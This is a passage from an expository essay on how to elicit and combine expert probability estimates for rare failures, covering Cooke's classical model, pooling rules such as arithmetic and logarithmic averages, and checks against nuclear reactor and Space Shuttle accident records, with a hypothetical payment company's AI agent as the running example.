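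*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews these attempts, and the early ones are not very impressive. Clemen held back one seed at a time in 14 of the studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least nine of the 14 about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same technique on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but when they extended it to 40 studies a year later, they found no significant difference.

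Cooke replied that holding back one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrated this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The weighted average moves to 68% for heads, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head instead leaves only 32% for the missing head. Over ten tosses, the weighted average gives the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that the equal-weight average gives them.

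The effect is real, but the example is a little unfair, because the test looks worst when the sample splits evenly. With seven heads and three tails, it errs in the other direction, and for a score that simply adds up the tosses, the errors cancel over many samples. The calibration score does not simply add up the questions, so some bias could remain, though the coin example doesn't show how much.

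Cooke also disputed the arithmetic in Lin and Cheng's first set of results. He compared the results with the published database and could not identify the studies that six of the 28 referred to. For a panel on sulphur trioxide, Lin and Cheng reported a combined score of 2.53 for performance weights on the full set of seed questions, while the database has 0.547. Cooke has an obvious stake in the method, but a discrepancy that large is a good reason not to use those results as evidence for or against it.

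In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues took 62 studies and tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions into a set for calculating weights and a set for testing them. Performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. Their median was also closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions, which gives some reassurance about the size of misses. The 75 million figure overstates the amount of evidence, because the same few hundred answers recur in different combinations.

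Colson and Cooke then applied Eggstaff's code to 33 newer studies, commissioned between 2006 and March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. They argued that very small sets of seeds give erratic weights, so in their main comparison they calculated the weights from 80% of the seeds, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, the chance of their doing better in that many studies would be about one in a thousand.

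On held-back seed questions, the performance-weighted averages had a calibration score about three quarters as high as the equal-weighted averages, but they were about twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore comes out ahead when the two scores are multiplied. A drop of a quarter is small for a calibration score that can vary by a factor of thousands within one panel, so Colson and Cooke have a fair case for calling this a good trade. But the lost reliability still matters when estimating rare failures. A payment company deciding how much money to keep in reserve, for example, might reasonably prefer the wider, slightly more reliable range.

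The test is also imprecise, because a study with ten seeds leaves only two for testing, and two answers provide very little information about calibration. If both true values fall inside the 90% range, the calibration score is 0.94 when they are on opposite sides of the median and 0.36 when they are on the same side, yet a perfectly calibrated expert would produce the two patterns about equally often. Averaging over many divisions and 33 studies removes much of this noise, but it doesn't show how the method would have done in any one study. In a panel on surgical procedures, performance weights looked better than equal weights on the full set of seeds but did worse on held-back seeds at every division that Colson and Cooke tried.

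Nearly all of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators or from data they collected. The 2019 elicitation on motor neurone disease, in which Williams and colleagues found that SHELF did best, is a small outside check. It had three experts and ten seed questions, and Williams and colleagues held back one question at a time. The classical model's medians were clearly closer to the truth than those of equal weighting, with a squared error of 14.7 against 26.6, but the two methods scored almost the same on two measures of the whole distribution. These results are compatible with either a modest advantage for performance weights or no advantage.

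### Too few seeds to tell experts apart

Bolger and Rowe object that the usual ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any busy specialist will agree to make.

With only ten seed questions, an overconfident expert is easy to mistake for a well-calibrated one. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time will capture at least eight of ten answers in 93% of tests. An expert whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time will still do so in 38% of tests. For someone whose ranges contain it half the time, like the engineer, the figure drops to about 5%.

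The reply to Bolger and Rowe is that real experts often differ by much more than 0.1. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 newer studies were statistically accurate. In those studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Some of that ratio comes from comparing the extremes of each panel. If ten experts were all perfectly calibrated and their scores varied independently, luck alone would still make the best score typically about 17 times the worst. A few answers can also change a poorly calibrated expert's score a hundredfold. But luck among well-calibrated experts can't plausibly account for a ratio of 890,000.

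So a short test can expose people who are badly overconfident, and panels seem to contain plenty of them. It is much worse at ranking the experts who remain, although the formula still gives them precise-looking weights. The motor neurone disease panel is a good example. With all ten seeds, the three experts received weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Without four of the seeds, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the excluded expert would have counted for most. (The exact figures deserve some caution, because the scoring formulas printed in the paper differ from Cooke's.)

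Those four seeds asked for a number of people per 100,000, whereas the other six asked for a percentage. The expert who lost all the weight had given very different answers from the others on those four questions and moved towards theirs after the group discussion. The expert may have struggled with small frequencies, or may just have been confused by the change of scale. Either way, a panel on the payment agent needs seeds with very small answers. Otherwise the organisers will weight experts by their skill with percentages and then ask them about failures per billion.

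### Weight that ends up on one or two people

In a third of the original 45 panels, optimised weighting gave all the weight to one expert. This happens because the organisers choose the cutoff for including experts to maximise the product of the calibration and information scores. Averaging a good expert with people who disagree usually widens the distribution and lowers its information score, so the optimisation drops the others unless they improve calibration enough to compensate.

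Cooke argues that experts given zero weight have not been rejected, because the smaller group that remains already reflects their contribution. Organisers can also remove experts one at a time to see how much the result depends on each. His argument is persuasive if the dropped experts said much the same as those who stayed. It is less persuasive when the panel is estimating the chance of an unusual accident, because the only expert on the bank's reversal system might also be bad at setting 90% ranges. Weighting would then remove the only answer that allowed for a failure involving that system. The organisers should at least show that expert's written reasons to the rest of the panel before the final estimates.

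The best test so far of whether concentration hurts comes from computer simulations in Calleo (2026), *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Calleo created artificial panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident by design. Each panel answered 20 seed questions, and Calleo then scored the weighted averages on 40 new questions, using a penalty that grows with the distance between the stated points and the truth.

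Optimised weights gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts. Their penalty on the new questions was between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weighting, so the testing helped very little with these weights. Weights without the optimised cutoff, which spread the weight over the equivalent of three or four experts, reduced the penalty by 16% to 19%. The optimised weights did no better in the runs where the seeds were fully independent, so the problem seems to be concentrating the weight on so few experts.

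This looks like a contradiction of the 26 wins in 33 studies, where the weights were also optimised. The two results use different yardsticks. Calibration times information gives a lot of credit for narrow ranges and takes no notice of how far a miss lands from the truth, while Calleo's penalty does take notice. His experts were also simulated, and nothing guarantees that real ones go wrong in the same ways or in the same proportions. Someone could settle this by running the 33 real studies through Calleo's penalty, with and without the cutoff. In the meantime, a panel that wants to weight its experts has a decent argument for setting the cutoff to zero and for publishing the equally weighted answer alongside. (Other ways of combining answers, such as averaging on a logarithmic scale, raise separate questions.)

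### Seeds that move together

The chi-square calculation treats seeds as independent, but real seeds are often correlated. In one of the 45 panels, on Dutch property, Cooke and Goossens had 16 seeds, the office rents in four cities in each of four quarters. Only four of the 16 rents came in above the median of the equally weighted average, which lowered the average's calibration score to 0.056. If one weak year for offices held rents down across the country, the panel made something closer to a single mistake than to twelve separate ones.

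Cooke knew about the assumption and defended it as a requirement. He argued that organisers want experts who would have nothing to learn from seeing the answers, so it is right to score them as though each answer were independent of the others. Calleo shows that this is too strict, because even an expert who knew everything that could be known in advance, and gave exactly the right probabilities for each city's rent, could score badly. An unforeseeable national slump would push all the rents into the same bins. The expert's misses would then cluster, and the formula would count the cluster as overwhelming evidence of bad judgement.

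Calleo simulated how often this happens to experts who really are calibrated. With independent seeds, a calibrated expert should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time, and the simulations came close to that. With strongly related seeds, the share rose to 14% for ten seeds, 25% for twenty and 68% for a hundred. Few panels use close to a hundred seeds, so the lower figures are more relevant in practice. Adding related seeds made the problem worse because it increases N in the formula much faster than it adds real evidence. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, as Calleo models it, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent seeds.

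Calleo then estimated how many independent seeds would carry as much information as the seeds in three published studies, each of which had asked about similar quantities in different regions and periods. The 21 seeds in a study of political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. The 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates are rough because they depend on how he described the relations between the seeds. For the study of political violence, the estimate ranged from 8 to 15.

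If the engineer's 20 seeds were worth only 11, T would fall from 20.4 to 11.2 and the calibration score would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.01, which is 75 times higher but still poor. Real panels show a similar pattern. In the political violence study, all 15 of the experts whom Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001, and optimised weighting gave 98% of the weight to the least bad of them. The correction raised the scores, but the panel was still poorly calibrated.

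Calleo also re-scored 453 experts in 45 published studies. Three quarters of them had calibration scores below 0.05 under the usual formula, but the share falls to 52% if every two seeds are assumed to count as one independent seed. The same assumption would shift more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 44% of the studies, but would change which expert has the most weight in only 9%. Related seeds are therefore a bigger problem for organisers who use the score to decide whether a panel is trustworthy than for those who only want to know which expert should get the most weight.

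Correcting the scores made the simulated panels' answers to new questions very slightly worse. The uncorrected formula penalizes every expert too heavily, but it penalizes bad experts the most, and exaggerating their penalty did no harm in these panels. The correction still matters if a company quotes the score to a regulator, because it makes the score mean what it is supposed to mean.

Related seeds also cast some doubt on the validation studies. If the organisers divide the 16 Dutch rents at random, the same slump affects the seeds used for weighting and the seeds used for testing. An expert who happened to be pessimistic about property that year will do well on both, and performance weighting will seem to have identified skill when the expert was only lucky. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds on the same side of the division. Colson and Cooke tried every possible division regardless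 of how the seeds were related, so this effect could have contributed to some of their 26 wins. How many depends on how closely related the seeds were in each study.

No formula can fully correct for related seed questions once the answers are in. If all the rents turn out lower than the experts estimated, the experts may have shared a bias or the market may have surprised everyone, and one year's answers can't show which. Records from earlier years would help to separate the two. It is easier to choose varied seeds at the start and record what each one measures, where and when. For the payment agent, fraud totals from twenty countries in the same quarter would be a poor test, because one new scam could change them all. A mix of fraud totals, bank outages, disputed invoices and reversal times would take longer to put together but would come much closer to twenty independent questions.

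## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Once organisers have decided how much weight to give each expert, they still have to choose what kind of average to take. For rare failures, this choice can change the answer more than a hundredfold. It hardly matters if two experts say 20% and 40%, because the usual rules give 29% or 30%.

Suppose the payment company asks five experts for the chance that a faulty update to its agent will cost customers $100 million in 2027. They answer 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

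### Four kinds of average

The linear pool is the ordinary arithmetic mean. If expert i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, the pooled probability is

p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The weights can be equal, as they are here, or come from seed questions. The logarithmic pool averages the experts' log odds instead:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The odds of a failure are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. For five equally weighted experts, that means multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. Small probabilities almost equal the odds, so taking the geometric mean of the probabilities gives nearly the same result (here 0.0158% instead of 0.0162%).

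The median is the middle estimate. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest estimates and takes the arithmetic mean of the rest.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 1-in-10 expert | If the lowest estimate were 1 in 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0% | 0.028% | 2.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.037% | 0.0055% | 0.037% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.016% | 0.0032% | 0.0010% |
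| Median | 0.010% | 0.0055% | 0.010% |

With the arithmetic mean, the company's expected loss for the year is about $2 million. With the geometric mean it is about $16,000.

One person's estimate accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean. Without it, the arithmetic mean would be 73 times lower, and the geometric mean only five times lower. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If a single expert says one in a trillion instead of one in a million, it falls by a factor of 16.

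### The case for each rule

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Applied to the five experts, the argument assumes that one has taken all the available evidence into account, that the other four add nothing, and that the organisers can't tell which one that is, even after seeing the answers. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being the informed one, so the probability of failure is a fifth of the sum of the estimates, or 2%. The essay also points out that decisions depend on probabilities, not on their logarithms. A real possibility that the one-in-ten expert is right matters much more to the company than whether an optimist meant one in 100,000 or one in a million.

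The argument depends heavily on the organisers having no idea which expert is the good one. If they give the expert who said one in ten only a 1% chance of being the good one, and divide the other 99% equally among the remaining experts, the combined estimate falls from 2% to 0.13%.

A reader of the essay offered a lottery as a counterexample to averaging. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with a case in which nine people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Judging by the sequence's length, they say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula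 that uses only the numbers can be right about both.

Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains the argument for the logarithmic pool, which treats log odds as a measure of evidence. An expert starts with some odds and multiplies them by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. On a logarithmic scale the factors add up, so averaging log odds averages the experts' evidence. If all five experts have the same evidence, and each is as likely to read it tenfold too high as tenfold too low, their errors tend to cancel. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also favors the rule because it gives serious weight to low probabilities, which the arithmetic mean does not.

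But an expert can give a low probability without having strong evidence. The essay gives the example of two experts who predict twenty tosses of a coin. One thinks the coin is fair, and so gives every possible sequence a chance of about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance, and so claims to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, the one-in-a-million expert on the payment agent may know only that companies rarely lose $100 million in this way, while the one-in-ten expert may have read the code of the next update. In that case, the estimates of four people who haven't read the code pull the logarithmic pool below the estimate of the one who has.

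The median rests on the weakest assumption about the experts' accuracy. It will be about right as long as roughly as many experts guess too high as too low, however large their errors. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how strong a warning is, and would still be 0.01% if the expert who said one in ten had said 99%.

The information the experts have in common therefore matters more than the method of averaging. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that geometric averaging suits experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. If each expert has private information, the group knows more than any one member, and any average of their estimates may not be extreme enough. A discussion like the one in the IDEA protocol moves a panel towards shared information, provided that the expert who said one in ten tells the others what is in the code.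 If the others still say one in a million after hearing the warning, their estimates should be taken more seriously.

### When an expert answers zero

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities, so if one expert answers zero, the result is zero whatever the other four answer. If another expert is certain that the failure will happen, the result is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore restrict the rule to people who give every possibility a probability above zero.

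Organisers can replace the zero with a very small number, but their choice of number affects the result. If the most optimistic of the five had said zero, replacing it with one in a billion would give a pooled estimate of 0.004%, and replacing it with one in a trillion would give 0.001%. It is better to ask the expert whether they meant "impossible" or "too small to worry about". A zero from that expert would leave the median unchanged and the arithmetic mean almost unchanged.

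### Properties that no rule can combine

Philosophers and statisticians have also compared the rules by the properties a good rule should have. Two of these seem hard to object to: the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event, and if they all give the same probability, the pooled probability should equal it. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have both properties and always produce coherent probabilities.

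If we take the median of the experts' probabilities for each outcome separately, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts agree that a loss had exactly one of three causes. Each gives a different cause 50% and the other two 25% each. The median for every cause is 25%, so the total is only 75%.

The logarithmic pool rescales the combined probabilities to total 100%, but this can change a probability that all the experts agree on. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) describe two people who both put the chance of a dry day at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be light or heavy. Pooling their probabilities for dry, light rain and heavy rain puts the chance of a dry day at 52%.

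That discrepancy is small, but it can be much larger for rare failures. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The first assigns 999 in a million to a double payment and 1 in a million to a payment to the wrong account, and the second assigns the reverse. Pooling the three outcomes (double payment, wrong account, no failure) gives a total chance of failure of about 1 in 16,000, although both experts said 1 in 1,000. Organisers who use this rule should ask experts for the total chance of failure and pool it directly.

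The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose two experts say 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and then a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a failure is coming as if it isn't. With the arithmetic mean, the answer is 27% if the experts update their estimates before the organisers average them, but 35% if the organisers average first and then update. The logarithmic pool gives 9.5% either way.

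Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this property is always desirable. An expert who gave the new evidence a higher probability before it arrived predicted better than one who gave it a lower probability, and arguably deserves more weight afterwards. Taking the mean first has this effect, raising the one-in-ten expert's weight from 50% to 65% in the example.

They also show that a rule can have all three properties only if it copies a single expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley rejected this kind of test because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. For a company setting a reserve, the properties are mainly useful as warnings about particular problems, such as the vanishing 1 in 1,000.

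### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled estimate further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log odds by a. With a at 2.5, a pooled estimate of 70% becomes 89%.

One of their two reasons is that errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the evidence supports 99%, an expert can be at most one percentage point too high but can be far too low, so the arithmetic mean tends to be too low. The other reason is that careful forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. If several people say 60% based on different evidence, someone who had all of that evidence could be much more confident.

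Applying the same formula to the five experts' logarithmic pool lowers it from 0.016% to about one in 3 billion, which is 3,000 times lower than the most optimistic expert's estimate.

The formula assumes that people who lack information move their estimates towards 50%, but someone who knows little about a rare failure is more likely to move towards a base rate, meaning how often such failures usually happen. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines extremising as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

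Extremising away from 50% instead of the base rate can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate for a failure is 1 in 100,000, and two experts with independent evidence both say 1 in 1,000. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 100, so together they multiply the odds by 10,000, which raises the probability to about 9%. Extremising away from 50%, again with a at 2.5, lowers the experts' estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32 million.

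If both experts had instead relied on the same incident report, the evidence would count only once and the answer would stay at 1 in 1,000. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can justify pulling the average back towards the base rate. In the published version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. A panel on rare AI failures usually has no agreed base rate and only a vague idea of what information its members share, so it has little basis for extremising.

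### Ten experts who read the same report

Experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of experts have a correlation of ρ, and all the experts are equally precise, averaging n of them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. At 0.5, even a thousand experts would not be worth more than two. (The same arithmetic applies to panels of language models that share training data.)

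Dependence between experts can change the combined estimate as well as its precision. Suppose the four lower estimates in the five-expert example are all based on one test of the agent, while the one-in-ten estimate is based on the update's code. An organiser might reasonably treat the four as one source, with a geometric mean of about 1 in 32,000, and give the two sources equal weight. The logarithmic pool then rises from 0.016% to 0.19%, and the arithmetic mean from 2% to 5%.

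Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) gives a formal way to allow for dependence between experts, but the organisers have to supply the correlations, and a panel of strangers answering a new question provides almost no data for estimating them. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) still lists correlated experts among the field's open challenges. Organisers can at least ask each expert which tests, data and papers they relied on, and recruit people who rely on different ones.

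### Comparisons on questions with known answers

On ordinary forecasting questions, the logarithmic pool has a good record. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremised version of the pool on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and the extremised pool beat several common alternatives. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. The commenter added that, in data from the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds consistently do better than the arithmetic mean on single yes-or-no questions. However, McAndrew and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found no consensus on the best method.

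Few of these comparisons concern events anywhere near as rare as one in 10,000, but a suitable test is feasible. Suppose a company asked experts about forty separate failures every year for five years, and the experts always disagreed as much as the five in the example. An arithmetic mean of 2% would then imply about four failures across the 200 questions. If the failures were independent and 2% were right, the chance of seeing none would be under 2%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the arithmetic mean. Distinguishing the median from the geometric mean would take tens of thousands of questions.

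The closest practical precedent is an NRC study of how often pipes break in nuclear reactors. The pooling rule affected the group estimates more than any other choice the analysts varied, including their correction for overconfidence. Geometric means were close to the panel's medians and generally agreed with operating experience, while arithmetic means were significantly higher. This gives some support to the geometric mean, but operating experience is a weak check on estimates for breaks too rare to have been observed.

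At a public meeting, NRC staff said the study used the geometric mean so that one panellist's extremely high or low value would not dominate. The geometric mean protects well against high values but, as the one-in-a-trillion example shows, much less well against low ones.

The study also took the geometric mean of the experts' upper limits (their 95th percentiles), according to an advisory letter to the NRC (2004). Suppose two experts put their upper limits at one in a million and one in 100. The group's upper limit is then one in 10,000, even though the second expert sees a 5% chance that the true rate is at least a hundred times higher. Averaging the two full distributions arithmetically would keep the upper limit close to one in 100.

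### What to publish

The company should publish all five estimates with the reasons for them, under code names if necessary, and say which experts relied on the same evidence. It should also give the arithmetic mean, the logarithmic pool and the median. If it needs a headline figure, it should choose the combining rule before it sees the estimates, so that it can't pick the result it likes. For setting a reserve, the arithmetic mean is a sensible default, since holding too much money usually costs less than running out.

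When the pooled estimates agree to within a factor of two or three, the choice of pooling rule matters little. When they range from 0.01% to 2%, the result depends almost entirely on whether the expert who estimated one in ten is right, and the company would do better to have someone else read the update's code than to keep debating how to average the estimates.

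## How expert estimates of rare hazards have turned out

Finding out which of the five payment experts was closest to the truth would take many years or many cases. Nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, a Caribbean volcano and the polar ice sheets have supplied enough of one or the other for at least a partial check. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

| Question | Who estimated | Estimate | Observed so far |
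|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt in a US water-cooled reactor | Reactor Safety Study, team of 60, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, within a factor of 5 | One accident in about 3,840 reactor-years |
| Core damage at five US reactors | NRC analysts and expert panels, 1990 | 1 in 11,000 per reactor-year on average | None, in fewer than 200 reactor-years |
| Pipe breaks in US reactors | NRC expert panel | A rate for each size of break | General agreement with operating experience; the largest breaks have never happened |
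| Loss of a Space Shuttle | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 per flight | Two losses in 135 flights |
| Loss of a Space Shuttle | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 per flight | Two losses in 135 flights |
| Dangerous activity at the Montserrat volcano | Weighted panel of scientists, from 1997 | Probabilities for named events over the coming months | Mostly better than an uninformed baseline |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 13 specialists, 2013 | Median 29 cm, 95th percentile 84 cm | About 2 cm from 1992 to 2020 |
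| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 22 specialists, 2019 | Median 26 cm with 2°C of warming, 51 cm with 5°C | About 2 cm from 1992 to 2020 |

### Reactor accidents in the United States

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a reactor accident in which the coolant escapes and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* puts their estimate at roughly one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

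The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used a risk model instead of a poll. Over three years, a team of 60 people started from initial failures such as a burst pipe and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They calculated how often each system would fail from data on pumps, valves and human error, and used expert judgement where data were thin. Adding up all the paths gave an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years by then, without a melt. Even if the true rate had been one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been an 82% chance of seeing none in that time.

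In 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. This is the only core-damage accident in the 3,840 reactor-years that Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, counts for American water-cooled reactors. At the study's central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents over that period is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, the expected number is 0.96. Exactly one accident is 2.3 times as likely at the top of the range as at the central estimate. That is weak evidence that the central estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that the estimate was absurd.

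Even before the accident, the NRC had said it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable, following a review by a committee led by Harold Lewis. An industry response, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

The study was more clearly right about which kinds of accident to worry about. Most engineers then thought the greatest danger was a large pipe break. The study showed, as the NRC later noted in a guide to risk assessment, that small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several backups could matter more. The Three Mile Island accident began with a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and the operators misread what was happening. A ranking of failure modes can evidently be useful even when their estimated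 total probability is doubtful.

The study's 1990 successor, NUREG-1150, included NRC procedures for formal expert elicitation. For the five reactors it covered, it estimated an average of about one core-damage accident per 11,000 reactor-years. Those five have since run for fewer than 200 reactor-years in total, so if the estimate is right, the chance of an accident among them by now was under 2%.

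Estimates for individual parts are easier to check, because parts fail often enough for the failures to be counted. The NRC reports that early expert estimates of how often accident-starting events occur were too high. When it compared modelled and actual reliability for five types of safety system, four matched reasonably well, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. The pipe-break panel's pooled estimates also generally agreed with experience. Experts therefore did fairly well on individual parts, often erring on the pessimistic side when they were wrong, and the disagreement is mostly about the overall estimates.

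### Does the world's record contradict the models?

Critics of the models usually count accidents worldwide, which gives them more data but leaves more room for disagreement. By 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Published counts of core-damage accidents range from three to eleven, depending on whether the analyst includes early and experimental reactors and whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 count as one. These counts give rates of about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years to one per 1,300, or 4 to 15 times the 1975 estimate.

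*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the three to five core-damage events that have occurred with the one expected at a cautious modelled rate of one in 10,000. If that rate were correct, the chance of three or more events would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more about 0.4%. The evidence against the models is therefore either suggestive or strong, depending largely on whether the core damage caused by a single tsunami counts as one event or several.

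Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts Fukushima as three accidents because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for an average rate, but a significance test that treats the three meltdowns as independent exaggerates the evidence. The same happens with related seed questions when the estimates for them are all wrong together.

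Raju mainly disputes the accident rates claimed by companies that sell newer reactors, which range from one in 1.4 million to one in 10 million reactor-years. Using eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, with Fukushima counted as three, he puts the probability that these claims are right at less than one in a billion billion. The probability stays tiny even when he lets safety improve with experience. However, he assumes that safety has improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors, while the least ambitious vendor claim is a rate about 740 times lower than the fleet's average. His assumption therefore makes that claim very unlikely before he counts any accidents. The calculation shows that reactors in general have been far less safe than vendors claim new ones will be, but it can't test a new design that has hardly run.

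His explanation of how a risk model can go wrong is more persuasive than his probabilities. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent one in ten chance of failing each year, exactly 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. When a model multiplies probabilities for separate parts, someone has to notice what could break them all, just as the payment company has to notice that one faulty update could misdirect a thousand payments.

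Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner at the time, objects to dividing accidents by reactor-years because it treats all reactors, past and present, as interchangeable. Four US presidents were assassinated between 1789 and 2000, a rate of about 1.9% a year, but nobody would use that rate to estimate the risk to a president with modern protection. He also imagines an astronaut whose spacecraft has failed once in five flights. The four successes are reassuring if they came after the failure but not if they came before it, although the count is the same. Regulators demanded major changes after both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so he sees little value in using the old totals to judge current reactors.

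This argument works much better for today's estimates than for older ones. Improvements made after Three Mile Island are no reason to ignore that accident when judging a 1975 estimate that covered the same kind of reactor. And if every accident leads to changes that make earlier experience irrelevant, no accident could ever count against the current models. The NRC does concede that a large gap between the models' estimates and the worldwide accident record is a good reason for analysts to re-examine their methods.

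There have been too few nuclear accidents to establish how quickly safety has improved. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, assumed a constant rate and got about one accident in 1,500 reactor-years. When they allowed a steady decline, the estimate for 2011 fell to about one in 31,000, close to what the industry's models gave. Fukushima, which they counted as one accident, raised the constant-rate estimate by 8% and more than tripled the declining-rate estimate. In a third model, which gives recent years more weight, it raised the estimate about tenfold.

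*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the nuclear industry's models greatly understate the risk of accidents. But in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found large improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate of core damage similar to the models' current figures. They studied near misses, which provide more data than accidents alone. These were events that could have led to core damage, mainly at second-generation Western reactors. They had to estimate how likely each near miss was to become an accident, and they took parts of that calculation from the models themselves, so their result is not a fully independent check.

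The record is strong evidence against claims of one in a million and against any single figure for all the world's reactors. It is much weaker evidence against the estimate of one in 20,000 for American reactors, and it is of very little help in judging whether today's figure for a particular plant is right.

### The Shuttle: one in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle ran from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

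By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. Two or more losses would happen about 39% of the time at the engineers' rate of one in 100, and about once in a million times at the managers' rate of one in 100,000. Feynman collected the engineers' opinions after the first loss, so a fairer test uses only the 110 flights after *Challenger*, in which NASA lost *Columbia*. The chance of at least one loss in those flights is 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.11% at the managers', which still favours the engineers by about 600 to one.

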